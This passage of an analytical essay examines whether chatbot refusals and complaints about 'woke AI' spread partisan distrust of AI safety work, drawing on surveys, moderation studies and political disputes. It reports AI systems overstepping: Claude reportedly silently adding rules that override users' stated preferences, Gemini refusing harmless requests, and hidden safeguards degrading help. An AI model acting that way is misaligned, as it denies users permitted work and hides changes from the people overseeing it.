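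Most of the later change was among Democrats, whose share rose by 15 points in four years. Musk's purchase of Twitter is an obvious possible cause, but respondents weren't asked for their reasons. In 2024, 71% of Republicans thought big technology companies favoured liberal views, up from 64% in 2018. Half of Democrats thought the companies treated both sides equally, and the rest were split almost evenly over which side the companies favoured.

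The parties disagreed more about fact-checkers than about censorship. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*, report that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought fact-checkers favoured one side. That was six years before Meta dropped its fact-checkers. There seems to be no later survey with the same question, so it isn't known whether the gap has grown.

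### Why Twitter suspended more conservatives

Conservatives were right that Twitter suspended them more often. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter accounts active in October 2020, half of which had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

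The researchers had also recorded which news sites each account linked to in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites (20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake). Because many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, they also collected ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between the parties. By those ratings, the median Trump supporter in the sample shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. Trump supporters still shared far more of these links by the Republicans' ratings alone.

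So a platform could have applied one rule to everyone and still suspended far more conservatives, just as a chatbot with even rules can refuse one side more. The figures below are invented, but they come close to the real suspension rates:

| | Platform A: same rule for both sides | Platform B: harsher on conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who often share low-quality news | 45% | 25% |
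| Liberals who often share it | 10% | 25% |
| Frequent sharers suspended | 40% on both sides | 70% of conservatives, 17% of liberals |
| Other accounts suspended | 2% | 2% |
| **All conservatives suspended** | **19%** | **19%** |
| **All liberals suspended** | **6%** | **6%** |

Someone who saw only the last two rows could not tell the platforms apart. Platform B is a poor description of Twitter, because the sharing data show that the two groups clearly behaved differently. But Twitter's policy could also have been biased, and Mosleh and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out.

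They also didn't know why Twitter suspended each account. After the Capitol riot, Twitter said it had removed more than 70,000 accounts for spreading QAnon, a conspiracy theory popular with some Trump supporters. Some of the suspensions in the sample may have come from that purge. If so, sharing low-quality links would be correlated with the behaviour Twitter punished, but wouldn't be the reason for those suspensions.

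The difference in sharing also appeared in seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and people in 16 countries. The researchers note that people who post about politics aren't typical of their parties, and that the pattern could change. Conservatives may also share more false news because conservative politicians and commentators supply more of it, even if they are no more gullible than liberals.

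### Who decides what counts as misinformation

Critics replied that the word "misinformation" is itself biased. The New American's *Study*, a hostile response from the right, rejects fact-checkers as judges. The Republican ratings and the ranking they helped produce largely resolve that objection. Reason notes that the balanced sample put the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* among the more trustworthy sources, alongside *The New York Times*. Sites such as Real News Right Now ranked at the bottom.

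A better objection is that the study rated websites rather than individual claims. *False memories to fake news*, a 2026 history of the term "misinformation", notes that researchers often apply it to any post that links to a source known to be unreliable, and objects that this misses every falsehood without such a link. The method can also count a true story from an unreliable site as false. Users who shared the laptop story were linking to a newspaper that the raters considered fairly trustworthy, so low-quality sources can't explain Twitter's most famous moderation decision, even if they explain how it treated conservatives on average.

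Researchers also disagree about the ratings they use. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on a popular website that places news outlets on a left–right scale. It traces the site's idea of bias to a political campaign against the press, which makes its complaint nearly the opposite of the conservative one.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided both website ratings and professional judges. They used Community Notes on X, where a correction appears under a post only if users who normally disagree rate it as helpful. Among 218,382 proposed notes, 60% were on Republicans' posts and 40% on Democrats'. Users approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats'. Multiplying the two differences gives the overall ratio:

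*(60.05 ÷ 39.95) × (10.41 ÷ 6.78) ≈ 1.50 × 1.54 ≈ 2.3*

Users therefore corrected 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, although Democrats still posted more on X. The first factor could mean that more Democrats write notes. But if they were flagging opponents' posts indiscriminately, the mixed group of raters should have rejected more of those notes, and it rejected fewer.

This is the strongest reply to the charge that the judges were biased, though opponents can agree and still be wrong. The size of the difference also depends on how the researchers identified each user's party. The ratio was 1.7 using one of their two main methods alone and 2.1 using the other.

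Critics of fact-checking also often rely on unequal totals. *PARTISAN TILT*, from the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, reported that PolitiFact rated 50 of 54 statements by Trump on the false side of its scale over ten months. That could reflect how accurate the statements were, how PolitiFact judged them or which ones it chose to check. The choice of material matters in research too. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* drew 80 items at random from more than 775,000 and found that liberals were somewhat better at telling true news from false but also more inclined to believe what suited them.

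### Who carried the distrust to the researchers

Most Republicans were already suspicious of platforms in 2018, but the researchers' serious trouble began in 2023, after the Twitter Files, with letters from Congress and a lawsuit. This timing suggests that ordinary users' distrust didn't spread to researchers by itself, since the trouble should then have grown gradually as people became suspicious. The observatory had to handle document requests and legal bills, and DiResta puts the bills for the class action in the millions of dollars. A drop in its public reputation, if there was one, would have harmed it much less.

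The two sides also largely agree on who did this. In *Happy July 4 we beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta blames a handful of writers, Musk, members of Congress including Jordan, and the lawyers and officials who brought the cases. One of those officials, Eric Schmitt, sued the Biden administration as Missouri's attorney general and is now a senator. His office claims credit in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026).

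Republicans became more open to limits on online speech even as the government was closing offices. IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, found that the share of Republicans who wanted internet speech to be uncensored fell from 67% in 2022 to 57% in 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 31% to 41%. Pew Research Center found that in 2025, 43% of Republicans wanted the government to restrict false information online, slightly more than in 2023. Democrats' support for such restrictions has been highest under Biden and lowest under Trump. These shifts suggest that people judge moderation partly by who is in charge of it.

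Politicians and litigants therefore seem to have done the most to spread distrust of misinformation researchers, but voters may have encouraged them. A party whose supporters overwhelmingly believe that platforms censor them has good reason to hold hearings on the subject. Nobody appears to have polled Americans about misinformation researchers over these years, so we can't check whether ordinary Republicans came to distrust them, or whether they did so before or after the hearings. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) reports from a survey of 1,010 American social media users that people's support for these measures depends partly on whether they consider them fair, but this doesn't show that people who think the measures unfair also distrust the researchers.

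Believing that social media companies censor users did not consistently go with wanting more regulation. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation of big technology companies fell from 48% to 45% between 2020 and 2024, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 60%.

In the experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden, the endorsement reduced trust in the journal more than trust in scientists in general. With social media, Twitter and Facebook made the decisions that angered conservatives, but the observatory suffered the worst damage. Its election work has ended, while both companies are still in business. A university centre that depends on grants is easier to close than a large company. So even if refusals had very little effect on public trust in AI safety work, the institutions that do this work could still be at risk.

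### How far chatbots resemble social media

The comparison holds in these respects:

- **Hidden comparisons.** A suspended user, like a refused one, sees what happened to them but not how the company treated similar people on the other side.
- **Existing suspicion.** Most Republicans already think technology companies favour liberals, so a new refusal, like a new suspension, fits what they expect.
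- **A broad label.** Platforms' "trust and safety" teams handle child abuse and terrorism as well as political posts, so their name is about as broad as "AI safety".
- **Little-known researchers.** Most people would depend on someone else to tell them what AI testing bodies do, as they did with the Stanford Internet Observatory.

It fails in others, and most of these make a repeat less likely:

- **Public posts and private conversations.** When a platform deletes a post, it takes away the user's own words and their audience. Someone whose chatbot won't write a poem can still write one and publish it. On the other hand, a chatbot's answer is the company's product, so users may take a slanted answer as the company's own opinion.
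- **Account bans and single refusals.** Trump lost a following of more than 88 million people when Twitter banned him. A refusal usually costs one user a few minutes, and rewording the request may get around it.
- **Competition.** A banned Twitter user could not take their followers to another site. A chatbot user can switch in a minute, which should keep more of the distrust with the original product.
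- **Evidence.** Researchers could count suspensions on Twitter from outside, but only the companies can count refusals in private conversations. Outsiders can, however, send a chatbot as many paired prompts as they like, which nobody could do with Twitter's moderators.

The researchers' role also differs. The Election Integrity Partnership sometimes recommended action against posts, though the platforms usually took no detectable action. This gave critics a real but weak connection between the research and the removals. Government and university groups that test AI models mostly have no such connection to refusals. Safety teams inside AI companies do, and politicians have already begun to question those companies about bias.

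## How politicians linked chatbot bias to AI safety

The first complaints about politically biased chatbots were about particular outputs and had little to do with AI safety. The people who later linked bias to AI safety were mostly officials who were objecting to several things at once.

### A poem for Biden but not for Trump

About two months after ChatGPT's release, users noticed that it would write a poem praising President Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. It refused the Trump request, saying it did not write "partisan, biased or political" material, according to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023). It then described Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". The fact-checking site Snopes confirmed the difference on 31 January 2023. Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* reports that a tweet about the difference reached 29 million views, and Elon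 Musk called it "a serious concern".

The Fox News host Laura Ingraham showed viewers a refusal with a different reason, that it was not in ChatGPT's "capacity to have opinions or feelings about any specific person", and spoke of a growing concern that people were turning ChatGPT into "another tool of the Left". The Daily Beast notes that some users had no trouble with the Trump request. Brookings, a think tank, got the one-sided refusal again in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write about Trump too. Several people saw the same split over more than two months, so refusal rates probably did differ, though nobody seems to have repeated the requests often enough to measure the difference.

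Both reasons ChatGPT gave were general rules, and the Biden poem broke both. Conservatives could therefore see that the stated reasons were false. According to Semafor, OpenAI's researchers had noticed that the model was refusing a category of requests it should have answered, but they didn't know why it refused this one.

OpenAI replied on 16 February. Its *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) acknowledges that users had shared outputs they considered politically biased, and accepts that many of their concerns were valid. It gives no examples, though Fortune (2023) suggested that the poem might be one. Bass's *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* (2023) reports that OpenAI promised research to reduce "both glaring and subtle" biases and said it would let users customize the chatbot. OpenAI also published its guidelines for sensitive subjects. On racism, for example,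 ChatGPT should describe other people's viewpoints rather than "judge one group as good or bad", according to Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023).

OpenAI published this reply under the heading "Safety", grouping a complaint about political poems with its safety work two years before a vice president made a similar connection.

### Google's historical images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got a black man and an Asian woman in uniform, and others got pictures of the American founders as black or Native American. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people but fulfilled the same requests for other races.

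Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in a company post that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Google restored the feature that August.

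Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the Trump refusal, but Google deliberately tuned Gemini for diversity and applied that tuning where it made no sense. The Gemini case therefore better supports critics who think developers build their values into their products.

Musk had already linked such values to danger, but in the opposite way from most later critics. In December 2022, he tweeted that training AI to be "woke", which he equated with lying, was "deadly". On this view, political bias is a safety problem because a powerful system trained to put ideology before truth could do terrible things. Someone who believes this has no reason to dismiss AI safety research and might want more of it.

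### What officials objected to

Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, made it easy to treat bias and safety as one subject. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and told agencies to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked the whole order, including the reporting requirement, on 20 January 2025.

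Officials' later statements also mixed the two subjects, to different degrees:

| | Objection to political bias | Objection to safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, as too strict and useful to large firms |
| House inquiry, March 2025 | Yes, as government censorship | Only where rules affected speech |
| AI Safety Institute, March–June 2025 | Yes | Yes, but testing for dangerous abilities continued |
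| Sacks on Anthropic, October 2025 | Yes, secondary | Yes, the main complaint |
| Defense Department and Anthropic, early 2026 | Mostly as a label | Yes, over limits on military use |
| Vance at Samford, December 2026 | Yes | None in the reported remarks on AI |

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 by saying that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which an earlier summit was named after. He later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

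Vance linked safety rules to bias in a passage that takes about a minute. He warned against letting AI be dominated by "massive players" who want to use it to censor people. He then said that the companies demanding the most regulation are very often those that already lead the market, so governments should ask who benefits when one of them asks for safety rules. He immediately went on to accuse governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to advance unpopular social agendas, and gave Gemini-style images of a black George Washington as an example.

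The point about market leaders is an old one in economics. Large firms can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor, and this could be true even if every chatbot were neutral. The George Washington images don't support that point, because Google's diversity tuning caused them, not safety regulation. Vance never claimed that regulation caused them, but a listener could easily conclude that the same people were behind the images and the regulation.

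Vance said his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He distinguished between protecting a child from an online predator and stopping adults from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also promised to protect American AI from "theft and misuse".

News coverage drew these distinctions less carefully. Deseret News (2025) reports that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement and called content moderation "authoritarian censorship". In the transcript passage containing this phrase, he said only that American AI would not become a tool for such censorship.

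### Inquiries and a new name

The House Judiciary Committee investigated social media before it turned to AI, and its chairman, Jim Jordan, had demanded documents from Stanford's misinformation researchers. In December 2024, the committee's Republican staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report that accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not Musk's xAI, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting what AI models could produce.

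Jordan asked about government pressure on lawful speech, which is reasonable for Congress to investigate. He did not ask the companies to stop testing models for dangerous abilities. But a company's discussions with officials about "safety" could include both speech and dangerous abilities, so its safety staff might have to hand over messages about both.

In the same month, *Wired* reported that the government had rewritten its agreement for researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. The government dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

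Lutnick's statement is probably the clearest official example of distrust spreading from content rules to a safety institution. The institute had tested whether models could help with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had no part in writing chatbots' rules about political jokes. Yet the renamed centre kept much of this work, and Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Britain had made a similar change in February, when it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The British Labour government had no complaint about "woke AI", so renaming an institute doesn't by itself show hostility to safety research.

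### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was scaring people into supporting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being afraid of where AI was heading. A few days later, Sacks added that Anthropic wanted to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California.

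California's main new law on powerful models, SB 53, required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It did not regulate what chatbots say about politics. Other state laws, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, were closer to what Sacks seems to have meant, but his phrase covered all of these laws.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 21 October. He listed areas of agreement with the administration, including a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and noted that SB 53 exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption partly rebuts the charge of regulatory capture, since most start-ups would have no compliance costs. On bias, he cited a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most of its competitors.

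### The Defense Department and limits on use

Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In January 2026, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the department wanted models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use. Amodei refused on 26 February.

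The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

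The department had a serious argument that did not depend on politics. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and officials did not want a supplier to add its own restrictions, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities.

Neither limit concerned whether Claude favoured Democrats in its answers, so "woke" had come to mean something much broader than political slant. A voter who already thought that Claude refused conservative requests might now suppose that the limits on weapons came from the same bias, but nobody seems to have tested whether voters made this connection.

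### Vance at Samford

Vance returned to the subject on 1 December 2026 at Samford University, a Christian university in Alabama. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections badly, and he was considering a presidential campaign in 2028, according to PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026). He said the creators of almost every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive. He added that they would build their worldview into every answer unless they were accountable to the public, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

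As an example, he said that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares coverage from different outlets, found that they reported this claim without further detail, so it is impossible to judge. Other users had made similar complaints a few days earlier.

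In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) reports that Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating platform, said Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' explicit preferences about skin tone. An Anthropic spokesman, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that some such reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work.

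If Kozloski's account is right, Claude did something worse than refuse, because he could not tell that it had disobeyed him. A conservative might call this woke AI, while a safety researcher might call it a failure of control, since an agent changed its instructions without reporting it. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the second is an argument for more research on controlling AI systems.

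In his reported remarks on AI, Vance did not attack safety research or testing. *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) also presents the speech as a warning about bias and free speech. In Paris, Vance had mostly warned about too much regulation, but at Samford he asked of AI systems, "who do they answer to?" and wanted new legislation. According to Semblen, he said that unless Congress protected free speech from AI, the next Democratic president would preside over "the worst censorship problem in 250 years of American history".

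A speech like this could still hurt AI safety work by drawing attention away from it. Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026) mentions fears that AI could escape human control, then calls political bias a "more insidious and subtle threat". Listeners might decide that bias deserves more of Congress's time without coming to distrust anyone who studies loss of control. The same report says bias may be hard to remove because powerful models "have proven difficult to control", which is much the same worry safety researchers have.

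### The case against "woke AI"

The critics' case has support beyond Vance's story about the burglar alarm. Brookings reports that researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded in early 2023 that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, argued that such bias could come from training data, designers' conscious or unconscious decisions, or user feedback. More recently, Americans of both parties rated most chatbots' answers as left-leaning without knowing which company had made each chatbot, and some models refused users who said they were conservative more often than those who said they were liberal.

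Chatbot bias is more serious because a handful of developers make the models behind most chatbots, whereas a slanted newspaper competes with hundreds of others. If those developers hire similar people and train on similar text, a user who switches chatbots may find the same slant.

The people who write chatbots' rules are unelected, and some of the rules have been secret. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in the model's documentation that certain safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Pearl reports that these safeguards made the model's help with some tasks worse without refusing them, which angered AI researchers in particular. Anthropic apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The safeguards were not partisan, but having hidden them would make it harder for Anthropic to convince conservatives that it was not also hiding political restrictions.

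Together, these points give critics a real reason to worry about safety regulation. Competition is the main remedy for a biased chatbot, because users can leave and new companies can offer them something different. If licences and compulsory tests make it expensive to start an AI company, they protect the existing developers and whatever slant their models have. I think this is a better argument than the claim that safety is a cover for censorship, since it holds even if every safety researcher is sincere. But it depends on how legislators write the rules. A law that exempts small developers, as SB 53 does, protects the large ones much less, and testing whether a model will help with nerve agents doesn't favour either party.

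### Selective outrage and government pressure

Defenders of the companies reply that officials have been selective. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance made his exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed the instruction on an employee. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI apologized.

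These are some of the best-documented cases of a chatbot's instructions pushing it towards a political position, and Vance doesn't mention them in his reported remarks. The exception for Musk also fits poorly with the evidence about ordinary answers. In the anonymous ratings that Westwood and colleagues collected in 2025, participants saw a left slant in the answers of Musk's models too, so an owner's politics seem to be a poor guide to how people perceive a model's answers.

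Officials who complain about censorship have also pressed AI companies over what their models say. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a test in which several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the answers might be deceptive business practices, though Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. That month, Trump also signed an order on "Preventing Woke AI", which affects what models the government buys.

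The First Amendment restricts the government, so a state official's threat over a chatbot's answer raises a constitutional free-speech problem that a company's refusal to write a poem does not. Vance blurred this difference when he said that "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech".

This reply hurts the officials' credibility more than it weakens their claim. People in both parties saw a left slant in other models, and the officials' hypocrisy about Grok doesn't change that. But the hypocrisy does suggest that some officials object less to political influence over chatbots than to the other side having it.

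### Distrust from the left

Many people on the left distrust AI companies for the opposite reason, that they seem too close to Trump. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had made to a pro-Trump political group, and to the use of OpenAI's technology by Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

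The campaign grew quickly after 27 February, when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Organizers soon claimed more than a million participants, though their count included people who had only signed up or shared a post. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later tightened the wording, but many critics did not trust the assurances.

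Refusals played almost no part in this. People were angry about money, policing and war, and many moved to the company that Trump had called woke. These users seem to have distrusted one AI company while approving of another's safety limits. If polled that week, they might well have said they wanted more AI safety.

Some people on the left have an older distrust that does extend to AI safety research. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers criticized an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that talk of imaginary future catastrophes distracted people from the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Their objection had nothing to do with chatbots refusing requests, so refusals are not the only reason people can distrust AI safety work.

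### What the administration did next

The Trump administration pursued some AI safety measures in 2026 despite its hostility to "woke AI." In June, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result worked like licensing in practice, although the order disclaimed any such requirement. In October, the White House told AI companies to report security incidents, according to *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (Slashdot, 2026).

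The largest companies also signed voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, two days after Vance's speech at Samford, the White House said that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The six included Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Grok.

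Within one week, the administration both accused AI developers of imposing their politics on Americans and asked them to employ more safety staff. These positions are compatible, because someone who distrusts a company has good reason to want outsiders to check its work. An auditor is also one answer to Vance's question about who AI systems are accountable to. Officials may also have wanted more control over a powerful industry, in which case early access to models would appeal to them whatever they thought of safety researchers.

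The commitments are voluntary, and what officials did doesn't show what Republican voters believe. A voter who heard four years of complaints about woke chatbots may know nothing about auditors. The administration's change of policy also doesn't show that its earlier hostility was harmless. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests, partly on the grounds that it was left-wing, and he didn't ask for early access to new models until about 17 months later. The government still tested some models during that time by agreement with their developers, but developers could decline.

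## What polls show about trust in AI safety by party

In the surveys that cover both 2024 and 2026, Republicans' distrust fell and Democrats' rose, even as the campaign against "woke AI" intensified. If refusals that seemed to favour the left had turned conservatives against AI safety work, Republicans' distrust should have grown faster than Democrats'. The results count against the strongest version of that claim, but a new president took office in between, and this probably changed people's answers more than any chatbot did.

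### Confidence in companies and in the government

In 2024 and again in February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and that the US government would regulate it effectively. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of each party with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

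| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Government | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Government | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |

The relative swing is the Republicans' change minus the Democrats' change:

*companies: −7 − 6 = −13 points*

*government: −9 − 20 = −29 points*

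The prediction requires both swings to be positive, but both are negative and too large to be chance. The later survey had 5,119 respondents (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). If each of the four percentages behind a swing has a margin of error of about three points, the margin for the swing is about 3 × √4 = 6 points.

The question about companies is more relevant to refusals because companies write the refusal rules. A Republican who thought OpenAI and Google had built their politics into their chatbots would have good reason to say the companies were not developing AI responsibly. More than half of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies in 2026, though the share was smaller than in 2024.

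Some of the best-known complaints, including those about the Trump poem and Google's historical images, came before the 2024 survey, so any damage they did to trust would already be in the 2024 figures and wouldn't appear as a change since then. However, the parties were only one point apart in their trust of companies that year, so the early complaints don't seem to have made Republicans more distrustful than Democrats.

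### The change of president

"The US government" changed from Joe Biden's administration in 2024 to Donald Trump's in 2026. People usually trust the government more when their own party runs it, so a large swing on that question would be likely even without complaints about chatbots.

Trust in AI regulation also depends on who regulates. In March 2025, Pew asked about 3,600 Americans how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States, while 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted the European Union. Many Democrats evidently distrusted the US government as a regulator without objecting to regulation, and the same could have been true of Republicans under Biden.

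The question about companies has a similar problem, since the heads of several AI companies had become friendlier with Trump by 2026. If this alone would have produced a swing of −20 points, and anger about woke chatbots pushed it back by 7, Pew would have measured −13. It would also have measured −13 if the new president had accounted for the whole swing and the chatbots for none of it.

Pollsters could have separated the two effects by also asking in both years about the government's ability to regulate something else, such as medicines. The swing on that question would have given a rough estimate of the president's effect. If it was also −29, the change of president could account for the whole swing on AI, while a swing of −40 would suggest that something particular to AI had made the Republican swing smaller. Without such a question, the Pew figures rule out only an effect of refusals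 large enough to outweigh the change of president.

Comparing AI companies avoids part of this problem, because they all operated under the same president. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap for Anthropic was one point. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that all the AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right."

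Republicans rated Anthropic about as well as Democrats did, even though Trump had called it "radical left" and "woke", which suggests that the label did little harm. But if Anthropic would otherwise have gained the same advantage among Republicans as OpenAI, the dispute may have set it back by something like a dozen points relative to OpenAI. The same result would appear if Democrats rated Anthropic higher because they admired it for defying Trump. Either way, the dispute was about military use, and many respondents may never have used Claude, since Gottfried and colleagues found that at most about one adult in ten had.

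### Trust in AI and worry about its risks

A YouGov poll of 13–16 February 2026 found that Republicans trusted AI more than Democrats or independents did, even though perceived bias should also reduce their trust in AI itself. Those who trusted AI were still a minority in every party. Among all Americans, 58% had little or no trust in it and 35% had a fair amount or a great deal. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on a survey of 1–5 October, similarly found that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall.

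Republicans were once warier of AI than Democrats. Tech Brew reports that in earlier years of Pew's surveys, Democrats were more likely to be excited about AI, or equally excited and concerned. Concern then rose in all groups between 2021 and 2023. By 2025, 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were more excited than concerned, according to Mahoning Matters. This history fits poorly with the idea that refusals made Republicans wary, because part of their wariness predated ChatGPT and the difference between the parties disappeared while complaints about refusals were spreading.

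Concern about AI has stayed high since. In a later Pew survey, about half of adults were more concerned than excited about it, according to Park (2026) in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gives the share as 52%.

The parties' answers about the risks of AI depend a good deal on the question. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press helps to run. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* covers a poll from the same month.

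| Answer | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society (Eom and colleagues, 2025) | 47% | 50% | 49% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026) | 54% | not given | 76% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, 2026) | 29% | 45% | 53% |

The 24-point gap in the last row is probably the result most favourable to the claim, because someone who has come to see "AI safety" as a cover for censorship might well play down the risks. The rows don't show a trend, since the pollsters asked different questions, but the contrast with 2025 raises the possibility that the parties are moving apart.

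Loyalty to Trump is a simpler explanation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that he had resisted calls to slow AI development because he feared losing ground to China. A Republican who agrees with him will tend to answer that the risks are moderate and the pace is about right, regardless of what chatbots refuse to write.

A question in the same AP-NORC poll is a better test. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports that the shares of Republicans and Democrats were similar. This goal is close to what researchers mean by "AI safety", and it doesn't seem to be associated with either party. But the question didn't use the term "AI safety", so it couldn't measure dislike of the term itself.

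### Support for rules

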